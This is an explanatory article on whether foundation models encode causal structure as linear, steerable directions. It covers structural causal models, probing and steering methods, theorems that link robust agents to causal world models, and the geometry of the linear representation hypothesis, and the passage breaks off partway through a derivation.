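# Whether causal structure appears as linear, steerable directions inside foundation models

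## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to what actually came next. Some researchers expect such a network to learn the cause-and-effect structure of the world that the writing describes, even though nobody gives it a list of causes and effects. They expect it to store that structure as directions in the space of its internal activity, and they expect pushing the activity along one of those directions to change the output predictably.

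That expectation combines four claims that can fail separately. The first is that causal information is present in the network, so that an outside observer could work out from its internal numbers alone whether, say, the person in a story smokes. The second is that this information is linear, meaning that the answer corresponds to position along one direction or within a small flat subspace. The third is that the network uses the information, so that what it writes next depends on that position. The fourth is that a push along the direction changes the output as a causal model of the world predicts, in the right places and by the right amount.

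A model can contain information that no direction holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recurrent networks, an older design, store a word's position in a sequence in concentric shells. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure, in which a direction predicts a behaviour accurately but pushing on it does not reliably change the behaviour.

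### One cause with two effects

Causal models are usually written as structural causal models. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines these as models in which each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and some background factors, and the background factors follow a probability distribution. In the simplest case, those factors are independent of one another and act as noise. Each model has a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

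The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small example with a common cause. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. It makes her likely to grab a banana on the way to work, and it makes her likely to get a migraine. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Call the deficiency X, the banana B and the migraine M. One set of equations that fits the example's probabilities is:

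- X = 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0
- B = X, flipped with probability 0.1
- M = X, flipped with probability 0.1, independently of the flip in B

Out of 1,000 days, Cheryl is deficient on 200 and eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats one on 80 of the 800 normal days. She gets a migraine on about 170 of these 260 banana days, so someone who sees her eating a banana should put the chance of a migraine at roughly 0.65.

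Now suppose a colleague hands her a banana every morning and she always eats it. This is an intervention, written do(B = 1): it sets B from outside and cuts the arrow from X to B. Eating the banana no longer tells us anything about her potassium, and the chance of a migraine is 0.26, the same as on an average day. The barometer is the textbook example. Low air pressure lowers the mercury and causes the storm, but forcing the mercury down does not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this case to show why correlation alone cannot define causation. It adds that probability-raising is symmetric: if seeing A makes B likelier, seeing B makes A likelier too, so we cannot tell the direction of the arrow from the probabilities alone.

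Setting X itself, by contrast, gives the same probabilities as observing it. An intervention that makes Cheryl deficient raises the probabilities of the banana and the migraine to 0.9, the same values an observer would use after learning that she was deficient. This is because nothing in the model causes X, so the intervention has no incoming arrow to cut. The same is true of any variable at the top of the graph when no other cause is involved.

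In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Associational questions concern what seeing b implies about m, written P(m | b). Interventional questions concern what would happen to m if we set b by acting, written P(m | do(b)). Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have gone if something had been different.

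The third level needs more information than the second. If Cheryl was deficient and had a migraine on a given day, the equations above imply that normal potassium would certainly have prevented it, because a migraine on a deficient day means that no flip occurred, and a normal day without a flip has no migraine. But suppose instead that on one day in ten she has a migraine whatever her potassium, on another one in ten she has none whatever her potassium, and on the other eight she has one if and only if she is deficient. Every observed frequency and experimental result stays the same, but the probability that normal potassium would have prevented the migraine drops to eight in nine.

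Bareinboim and his co-authors prove that data at one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. Pearl applied this point to machine learning, arguing that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, however much data it gets. This argument is the main reason to find the claim about language models surprising.

### Inside a transformer

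Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector computed at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it, so the vector at each position is a running sum, known as the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares each stream to an addressable memory. Components called attention heads move information between token positions by reading from parts of one stream and writing to parts of another.

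At the end, every token y in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector u(y). The score of that token is the dot product h · u(y), where h is the final activation. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(y′))

The log-odds between two tokens a and b are therefore h · (u(a) − u(b)). Adding a vector v to h shifts those log-odds by v · (u(a) − u(b)), regardless of the text. This makes the last step of a transformer linear in log-odds by construction. The earlier layers are not guaranteed to be linear, but Lee and colleagues observe that experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the main theoretical results do not apply.

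### Reading activations and changing them

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. The first is linear probing, in which a researcher runs the model on many texts with known labels (smoker, non-smoker), records the activations, and fits a linear classifier or regression to predict the label from them. A good probe shows that the information is present and linearly readable where the activations were recorded, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sufficiently sophisticated instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

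Probe results also depend on how the researcher describes the variable. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", which carry the same information once one knows whose turn it is, reached 99%. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

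A steering vector is a direction v, often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If behaviour changes, activations along v can affect behaviour, but the model may not ordinarily rely on v, and v may not represent the concept it is labelled with. A direction that a probe uses to predict a concept accurately can also be poor for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this on 50 concepts by restricting probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially while the probes kept most of their accuracy, so much of what the ordinary probes had found predicted the concept but had little effect on later computation.

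Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and swaps in one piece saved from the first run. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that piece carries information that affects the answer. Patching can show that a component matters on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only route to the answer or that the same swap would work on other prompts.

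Joshi and colleagues place these methods on Pearl's three levels, with the network itself as the system under study. Their example is a model's refusal to answer a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal gives an association. Overwriting the activation and counting refusals gives an interventional result, but this is not enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism. The question of which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with is counterfactual.

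### Which causes, and what would be linear

Pearl's levels can thus describe the world or the network, and papers often use the word "causal" without indicating which. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) distinguishes three senses. Behind-data causality is the process in the world that produced the text. For example, smoking damaged people's lungs, and some of those people wrote about it. Represented causality is causal information in the text itself, as in the sentence "smoking causes cancer". Within-model causality is the chain of causes in the network's computation, as when an attention head carries "smoker" to the position where the model predicts a diagnosis.

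The claim is about causal structure in the world that produced the data, but the evidence comes largely from interventions inside the model, so it is easy to confuse the world's causal structure with the model's. Mohammadpour and Franke criticise earlier experiments in which each token depended on the token a fixed number of places back. An attention pattern that follows those positions automatically matches the true process, so the experiments cannot distinguish a mechanism in the model from knowledge of the world. Fluent text about causes is also weak evidence of such knowledge. A model could always complete "smoking causes" with "cancer" and still fail to raise the probability of cancer when a patient's history mentions forty years of smoking.

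The value of a variable is the most likely thing to be represented linearly, with non-smokers at one end of a direction and heavy smokers at the other. Some values are borderline cases. For example, some transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, which can lie in a plane but can't be captured by a single direction.

Finding a direction for each of two variables does not show that a network also has a direction for the existence or strength of the causal arrow between them. The network could have one clean direction for smoking and another for cancer, with nothing connecting them. It could also connect them through the weights of the layers that compute one from the other, without any direction that represents the connection.

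According to some theories, two concepts that vary independently should have perpendicular directions, so that moving along one leaves the position along the other unchanged. This is possible only when the space has enough dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional plane. Their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so moving along one inevitably changes the position along others. Large models have the opposite problem, because in a space of a thousand dimensions two random directions are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. Lee and colleagues report that critics have therefore discounted right angles as evidence about the concepts.

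### Should steering "smoking" move "cancer"?

Smoking causes cancer. If someone steers a model towards "smoking" while it writes about a patient, should the model's probability that the patient has cancer rise or stay the same?

One prediction, called isolation here, is that steering one concept leaves the others unchanged. An engineer would want this when switching a model from English to French, so that the change doesn't also turn kings into queens. The formal theory of Park, Choe and Veitch predicts isolation for causally separable concepts, which are roughly those that can vary independently in the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) only partly supports this prediction. Concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector may stay unchanged, but concepts entangled with it can change.

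The other answer, called propagation here, is that it should rise by the amount the causal model implies. If a model has learned that smoking causes cancer, and the push actually changes the probability it in effect assigns to the patient smoking, then the probability it assigns to cancer should change accordingly. Mohammadpour and Franke report a result of this kind in very small transformers, where pushing on a hidden common cause shifted the prediction of an effect about as far as Bayes's rule requires.

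Language and gender present no conflict because neither causes the other, but smoking and cancer do. A text can describe a smoker with or without cancer, so the two concepts seem causally separable in the technical sense, even though smoking causes cancer. Part of the disagreement may depend on the layer where the steering vector is added. At the final layer, nothing remains to be computed, so a vector towards "smoking" can raise "cancer" only if it already overlaps with the difference between the relevant unembedding vectors. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can still compute its consequences. The same model could therefore keep the concepts isolated when steered at the last layer and propagate effects between them when steered in the middle.

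Propagation is also ambiguous, because steering a model could act like evidence or like an intervention. In the example of Cheryl's bananas, steering the model towards "she ate a banana" should raise the probability of a migraine to 0.65 if it acts like evidence, and leave it at 0.26 if it acts like an intervention. Steering the deficiency cannot distinguish the two, because they give the same probabilities when a variable has no causes of its own. Steering an effect is more informative, because it can show whether the change also reaches the cause or the cause's other effects.

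Not every side effect of steering counts as propagation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changed others, using a list of 67 behaviours and three openly available models. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour often changes others too. But the pattern of effects does not look much like a causal model. Steering one of the models towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. The two effects would have the same sign if steering worked like observing evidence, and only one of them would exist if it worked like an intervention in a causal graph without loops.

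## Arguments that prediction and competent action require causal knowledge

One reason to expect causal knowledge in a trained system is that acting well may require it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design and training.

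In Richens and Everitt's setup, an agent observes some of the variables in a causal graph, makes one decision, and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. They consider changes to this environment through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as by fixing it or adding a constant to it. They also include mixtures, which select one of several interventions at random, and cases where the agent loses some of its observations. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the best possible average utility and the average utility it achieves.

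If regret is zero under every such change, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly. If regret is at most some small δ, the decisions determine an approximation, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph may omit arrows whose effect is about as small as δ, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under all these changes.

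### How decisions reveal the arrows

Cheryl's potassium deficiency causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines, and her case can show how the recovery works. Suppose a colleague sees whether Cheryl has eaten a banana and then decides whether to bring a painkiller. Bringing it is worth +1 if she gets a migraine and −1 if she doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. The colleague should therefore bring it whenever the chance of a migraine is above one half.

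Now consider a mixture. With probability q, someone makes Cheryl eat a banana and does nothing else. Otherwise someone makes her eat a banana and also gives her a migraine. Writing p for P(M = 1 | do(B = 1)), the overall chance of a migraine is 1 − q(1 − p). A colleague who chooses perfectly brings the painkiller when q is small and stops bringing it when this chance falls to one half, which happens at

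q = 1 / (2(1 − p)), so that p = 1 − 1/(2q)

An outsider who sees the choice flip at q = 0.676 can work out that p = 0.26. The choice flips at the same point when Cheryl is kept away from bananas, so p is still 0.26 and bananas have no effect on migraines. When her potassium is held at a normal level, the choice flips at q = 0.556 and p is 0.1. A similar mixture for low potassium gives p = 0.9, so potassium does have an effect. The outsider needs to know the utility function and be able to intervene, but doesn't need to observe any migraines. A colleague who confused correlation with causation would estimate p as 0.65 and bring the painkiller even at q = 1, which lowers average utility by 0.48 a day.

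The general proof holds every variable but one fixed, which separates direct arrows from indirect paths. It starts with the variables that the utility depends on directly and works back to their causes. Richens and Everitt tried a simple version on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the simulated agent to choose the worse option whenever this lowered utility by no more than 30% of the usual difference between the two options. The method still found the right direction of the arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

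### Whether a language model meets the conditions

A language model easily meets some of the assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds during pretraining, because the model's guess about the next token doesn't change the text. It fails when a model runs code or sends emails, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this assumption. The best decision must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, as it does in text prediction. Finally, the utility function must be known, and for pretraining it is the log-probability the model gave to the actual next token.

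Two further conditions concern the world. First, the set of variables must include all common causes. Such a set always exists, because it can include variables the agent never sees. Second, the world must not be finely balanced in a way that hides a cause. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies without changing its average, so that no decision ever depends on it. Such worlds have probability zero under any smooth distribution over the world's parameters.

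The theorem's demanding condition is low regret under every local intervention on these variables, including the hidden ones. Pretraining rewards low average error on text from the training distribution, which doesn't guarantee accurate predictions after an intervention that changes everyone's potassium. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have partial causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. They also point out that an agent that needs causal knowledge won't necessarily acquire it. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no amount of training on them can make the agent robust.

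A language model that met every condition of the proof might still contain nothing that looks like a causal graph. The proof uses only the agent's decisions, so it would also apply to a lookup table that listed the best decision for every intervention. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an outsider could calculate one from the other.

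### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to reach many different goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal consists of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then fix the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, to within

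√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent.

The proof again uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities. An experimenter asks the agent to take action a in state s many times and to commit in advance, through its first move, to either at most k attempts leading to s′ or more than k. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome, so the value of k at which its choice flips is close to the typical number of successes. Dividing that value by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the proof's guarantee did not apply, but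 the average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

The result requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching immediate goals even though nothing about P can be inferred from its choices. Next-token prediction also looks aimed at an immediate goal. However, a language model outputs probabilities, not just a best choice like their agent, so an observer can read its one-step predictions directly. A bigger mismatch is that those predictions are about text, and the model never observes the full state of the world that the text describes.

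Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret. Nayebi warns that when an agent sees only part of the state, low regret need not reveal the true transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can look identical on every goal of limited length. But low regret does require a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for clearly different bets.

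The recovered model is causal only in a limited sense. It gives the effects of the agent's own actions, if choosing an action counts as an intervention. Nayebi proves that the model does not, in general, determine the answers to counterfactual questions. It also omits causal links between variables at the same moment. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y. Almost every table of transition probabilities fits both X → Y and Y → X, and an agent can plan perfectly with the table alone. Such an agent could reach every goal involving smokers and cancer patients without knowing whether smoking causes cancer or cancer causes smoking. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to interventions on the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

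### The case that prediction is not enough

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and his co-authors proved, gives a precise form to Pearl's objection that learning from observed data stays at the level of association. For almost every structural causal model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but a different answer to some question about interventions. Cheryl's case shows how this happens. Over many days she eats a banana on 26% of them, has a migraine on 26%, and has both on 17%. At least three different worlds produce exactly these frequencies:

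| World | Chance of a migraine if someone makes her eat a banana | Chance of a banana if someone gives her a migraine |
|---|---|---|
| A deficiency causes both | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Bananas cause migraines | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Migraines cause banana-eating | 0.26 | 0.65 |

A network that reads only "banana, migraine" or "banana, no migraine" could predict the next entry perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the rows.

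This result is consistent with Richens and Everitt's, which places no limit on the data an agent learns from. If robust decisions require a causal model and the data cannot supply one, then training on those data will not produce a robust agent unless something else provides the missing information, such as a built-in assumption that happens to be right.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, go further and argue that large language models cannot be causal. To explain why the models still answer some causal questions correctly, they introduce the meta structural causal model, whose variables contain facts about other causal models. For example, smoking causes cancer, and doctors write that it does, so a model can pick up this fact by learning only which words go together. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models succeed at causal inference, they are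 merely reciting such knowledge from their training data. Their tests suggested that the models of 2023 did even this poorly. Today's models are far more capable, but this alone does not refute the conjecture, because a model that recited causal knowledge more reliably would also answer more questions correctly.

### What text adds to observation

Under the conjecture, text contains causal facts, which weakens Pearl's objection as applied to language models. The hierarchy theorem concerns data that record the values of variables as they arise naturally, but text often also describes how those values came about. People write up clinical trials, explain which change fixed a bug, and speculate about what would have happened if they had left home earlier.

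Richens and Everitt describe a standard way to make this precise. Each variable in the graph gets a second variable that represents interventions on it, with an arrow from the new variable to the original. Intervening then becomes ordinary conditioning in the larger graph. For example, Cheryl might record in her diary whether she picked up a banana herself or a colleague made her eat it. A good predictor of the diary will put the chance of a migraine at 0.65 when she picked it up herself and at 0.26 when the colleague made her eat it. It has learned the effect of an intervention from association alone. But this works only if the colleague's decision doesn't depend on Cheryl's potassium level. If the colleague brings bananas on days when Cheryl looks pale, the frequencies in the diary may not match the effect of the intervention.

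Text can thus teach a predictor the results of interventions that people describe accurately. The dispute with Zečević and colleagues is then about new cases, such as a patient whose combination of habits and drugs nobody has written about. Reciting known facts would not be enough to predict what happens to this patient, but a causal model could combine those facts. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested this kind of generalisation in a small transformer trained on text from artificial causal worlds.

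### What data cannot settle

If no text describes an experiment, some causal questions cannot be answered however much data there is. Suppose Cheryl's diary records her bananas, migraines and potassium levels, but no interventions. Bananas and migraines are independent once the reader knows her potassium level. This rules out many causal graphs, but three remain. A potassium deficiency could cause both, bananas could cause the deficiency and through it the migraines, or migraines could cause the deficiency and through it the bananas. All three graphs imply the same independences, but they differ in the effects of interventions. Making Cheryl eat a banana raises the chance of a migraine only if bananas cause the deficiency.

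The order of events can help distinguish the graphs, since effects do not come before their causes. If the deficiency always precedes the banana and the migraine, only the first graph fits. But a text may not describe events in the order they happened. For example, a case report may describe a tumour before it mentions the patient's forty years of smoking.

Hidden common causes are a problem even when the order of events is clear. Suppose a person's potassium level affects both whether they eat a banana at breakfast and whether they get a migraine that afternoon. If nobody records potassium, eating the banana helps predict the migraine. A method that draws an arrow from every event that improves a forecast would conclude that bananas cause migraines. Some algorithms allow for unrecorded causes and return a partial ancestral graph, which leaves some arrows undetermined.

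### Extracting graphs from trained predictors

Researchers have also looked for causal graphs in networks trained only to predict sequences. The variables in these graphs are the items of the sequence, so an arrow means that an earlier item influences a later one. In Mohammadpour and Franke's terms, such a graph describes the world behind the data only if the items are themselves the relevant parts of that world, which may be true of sensor readings but usually isn't true of a word like "smoker".

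In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) test whether transformers learn the regularities that algorithms for finding causal graphs rely on. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences that have a temporal order and satisfy standard causal assumptions. They also test transformers on artificial sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. The transformers learned the right conditional independences and a symmetry called Markov exchangeability, under which two sequences are equally likely if they start with the same token and contain the same transitions equally often. However, the transformers learned to rank probabilities correctly without matching their exact values. A correct ranking may be enough to find an arrow in a causal graph, but propagation, as the previous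 section defined it, also requires the right amounts.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, work with numerical time series. They prove that variable j influences variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

E[ (∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂Xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)² ] > 0

Nudging the earlier value must sometimes change the predicted distribution of the later one. The proof assumes that hidden variables do not create misleading dependencies, no effect is instantaneous, the model's input reaches back far enough to include every cause, and influences do not cancel exactly. Together, these assumptions make "helps to predict, given everything else in the past" equivalent to "causes". Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the conditional distribution would suffice, so the result is less specific to transformers than the title suggests.

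They trained a transformer to forecast simulated series, traced each forecast back to its inputs, and built a graph from the k most influential inputs for each variable. They compared graphs by F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported. The transformer matched or beat the established methods overall, and its advantage was largest on difficult data, such as nonlinear systems and systems whose behaviour changes over time.

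Sequences of discrete events are closer to text. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart, ICML 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs only a single sequence and a model already trained to predict such sequences. TRACE uses the model's probabilities to estimate how much information one event gives about a later one when the other events are known, and it draws no causal arrow between them if the estimate is zero. Math and Lienhart tested TRACE on simulated systems with 200 to 8,000 types of event and on vehicle diagnostic logs with 29,100. It beat the strongest baseline by more than 20 F1 points. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the ordinary training loss controls an upper bound on the error in the recovered graph, which directly links better prediction to better causal discovery.

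Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, examine the attention weights of transformers trained on records of real Othello and chess games. They treat the attention from a later move to an earlier one as the total influence of the earlier move along all causal paths. From this they calculate correlations between moves, then use an algorithm that allows for hidden causes to build a separate graph for each game. In one Othello game, Black's second move was possible only because Black's first had flipped a particular disc. The graph for that game had an arrow between those two moves and none from White's move in between.

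When Rohekar and colleagues tested the model on random legal games, it was more likely to suggest a legal next move if its attention implied a clear causal structure. This is only a correlation between the structure and the model's performance. They also acknowledge that attention alone supports only associational conclusions, and that causal conclusions require further assumptions.

### A recovery that did not survive its controls

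Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) began with a similar positive result in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They trained a Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer that carries information forward in a running state, to predict the next values of several time series. One matrix, W_in, maps the series into the model, and another, W_out, maps the model's internal vector to a forecast. They took the size of each entry in the product W_out W_in as the strength of an arrow in the causal graph. This readout seemed to recover the true graph. Interventional data also seemed to help it more than they helped Lasso, a standard form of sparse linear regression, in all 12 settings tested (p < 0.00001).

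Lade and colleagues then added controls. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a real arrow receives a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A plain linear model matched or beat Mamba on all six synthetic datasets. It scored 0.99 against Mamba's 0.93 on a dataset with ten randomly connected variables, and 0.94 against 0.52 on a three-variable chaotic system. In a separate set of 48 comparisons with well-tuned regressions, the bottleneck found the better graph in 6 and made the better forecast in none. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system whose true graph is known exactly, Mamba scored 0.72, while PCMCI, an established method that tests for conditional independence, scored 0.99.

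The apparent benefit of interventions mostly disappeared too. The original comparison added interventional data to the observational data, and Lade and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the advantage to the model having more data to learn from. The original interventions also replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step. With proper interventions that held the variable constant, the gap was significant in only 3 of the 12 settings and averaged 0.002. Even the gain that remained under random noise was not specific to neural networks. Granger's test, a classical method that checks whether one series helps forecast another, gained 0.095 with 30 variables, while the bottleneck gained no more than 0.054 at any size.

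These controls suggest that recovering a causal graph is weak evidence that a network has any internal component for causes. When the items are the relevant variables, come in causal order and have no hidden causes that would distort the graph, a good estimate of the conditional probabilities is enough to recover it. A regression can supply that estimate as well as a neural network can. The controls don't refute TRACE or the method of Wang and colleagues, which read graphs from predictions and sensitivities rather than from a product of two weight matrices. The rankings of the methods also depend on the data, since Wang and colleagues report that their transformer outperforms PCMCI on harder simulated systems.

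### Knowledge without a format

These arguments don't establish whether causal knowledge is represented linearly. A network might represent smoking as a single direction in one layer. Applying a nonlinear but invertible function to that layer's activations may remove the direction, but if the next layer first inverts the function, every prediction and decision stays the same. The agent's regret is therefore unchanged, as is any graph that an outsider could extract from its outputs.

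Nayebi comes closest to a theorem about internal structure. Under certain assumptions, including that neither agent's memory is larger than it needs to be, two agents whose regret shrinks to zero must end up drawing the same distinctions between situations. But their representations need to match only up to a reversible recoding, which can turn a straight line into a curve, so any reason to expect linear directions has to come from the network's architecture and how training shapes it.

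## A formal account of concepts as directions

A network can represent gender "as a direction" in at least three senses. The vectors for "king" and "queen" may differ in the same direction as those for "man" and "woman", a linear probe may be able to read gender off the activation, or adding some vector to the activation may change gender and nothing else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define each sense exactly and prove that, under certain conditions, all three correspond to the same direction. Their theory covers only the last step of the model, which takes the inner product of the final activation h with each unembedding vector u(y), and does not explain why training would produce such directions.

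### Concepts as pairs of words

In this theory, a concept is a variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. For example, the context "Long live the" affects whether the next word is likely to be masculine or feminine, and gender then helps determine whether the word is "king" or "queen". Each concept has two values, and the word determines the value, since "king" is always masculine. A list of word pairs that differ only in gender, such as king/queen and actor/actress, is therefore enough to specify the concept, and these are called counterfactual pairs.

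Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because no word can be both the French and the Russian version.

Specifying concepts by pairs of words has limits. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that king/queen is also an example of moving from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to the next one down. They add that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy by pairs of single tokens.

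### One direction for reading and another for steering

A concept has an unembedding direction if the difference vectors of all its pairs point in the same direction. For gender, u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) must both be positive multiples of one vector, u_gender, though the multiples can differ.

The theorem about probing follows almost at once from the log-odds formula for the last step of a transformer:

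log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α h · u_gender

where α is the positive multiple for this pair. If the next word is certain to be one of the two, a linear probe with weights proportional to u_gender gives the correct log-odds. A probe trained on text can end up with different weights. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French might also respond to masculinity, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

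Steering starts from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context should make a feminine word likelier without changing the odds of French over English among masculine words or among feminine words, and the same must hold for every other separable concept. If the activations for all such pairs of contexts differ along one vector, v_gender, then this vector is the concept's embedding direction ("embedding" is Park and colleagues' word for the final activation). It must satisfy

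v_gender · u_gender > 0  and  v_gender · u_language = 0

because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" have to rise while those of "roi" over "king" stay the same. The theorem about steering uses the same two conditions. Adding c times v_gender to any activation shifts the first log-odds by a positive multiple of c and the second by zero.

Nothing so far makes u_gender and v_gender the same vector. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has four words:

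| Word | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). At h = (0, 0) all four words are equally likely. Adding (1, 0) to the activation gives them scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which raises the probabilities of a feminine word and of a French word from 0.50 to 0.73. Adding (1, −1) instead gives scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also raises the probability of a feminine word to 0.73 but leaves that of a French word at 0.50. So (1, 0) is the right vector for reading gender, but (1, −1) is the one that steers gender without changing the language.

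### Angles that training leaves open

The gender and language directions in this example meet at 45 degrees, but the angle has no effect on the model's output. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transposed inverse of A, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores equally and the softmax cancels the shift.

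If A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), it moves the four words to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. Gender and language are now perpendicular. The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which is also the new reading vector. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for the square and the original.

An inner product turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one example, but training gives no reason to prefer it. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes the vectors for causally separable concepts perpendicular, and they call any such inner product causal. It has the form xᵀMy for some symmetric positive definite matrix M.

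With such an M, the vector M u_gender has a positive dot product with u_gender and a dot product of zero with u_language. These are the two conditions on v_gender, so

v_gender = M u_gender

up to a positive factor. A causal inner product thus converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction for steering it. The proof requires enough separable concepts for their directions, together with gender's, to span the whole space.

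### From word statistics to an inner product

To find M directly, we would need accurately measured directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a token y at random from the vocabulary, v_gender · u(y) is independent of v_language · u(y), and likewise for every other pair of separable concepts. Knowing that a random token is French should not help us guess its gender. This assumption applies to the vocabulary, where each token counts once, and separable concepts may well be correlated in running text.

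The proof needs only zero correlation. Writing Σ for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, zero correlation means

v_genderᵀ Σ v_language = 0,  or  u_genderᵀ M Σ M u_language = 0

If M = Σ⁻¹, the middle part MΣM reduces to M, and the equation only repeats that gender and language are perpendicular. This gives the formula that Park and colleagues use in their experiments:

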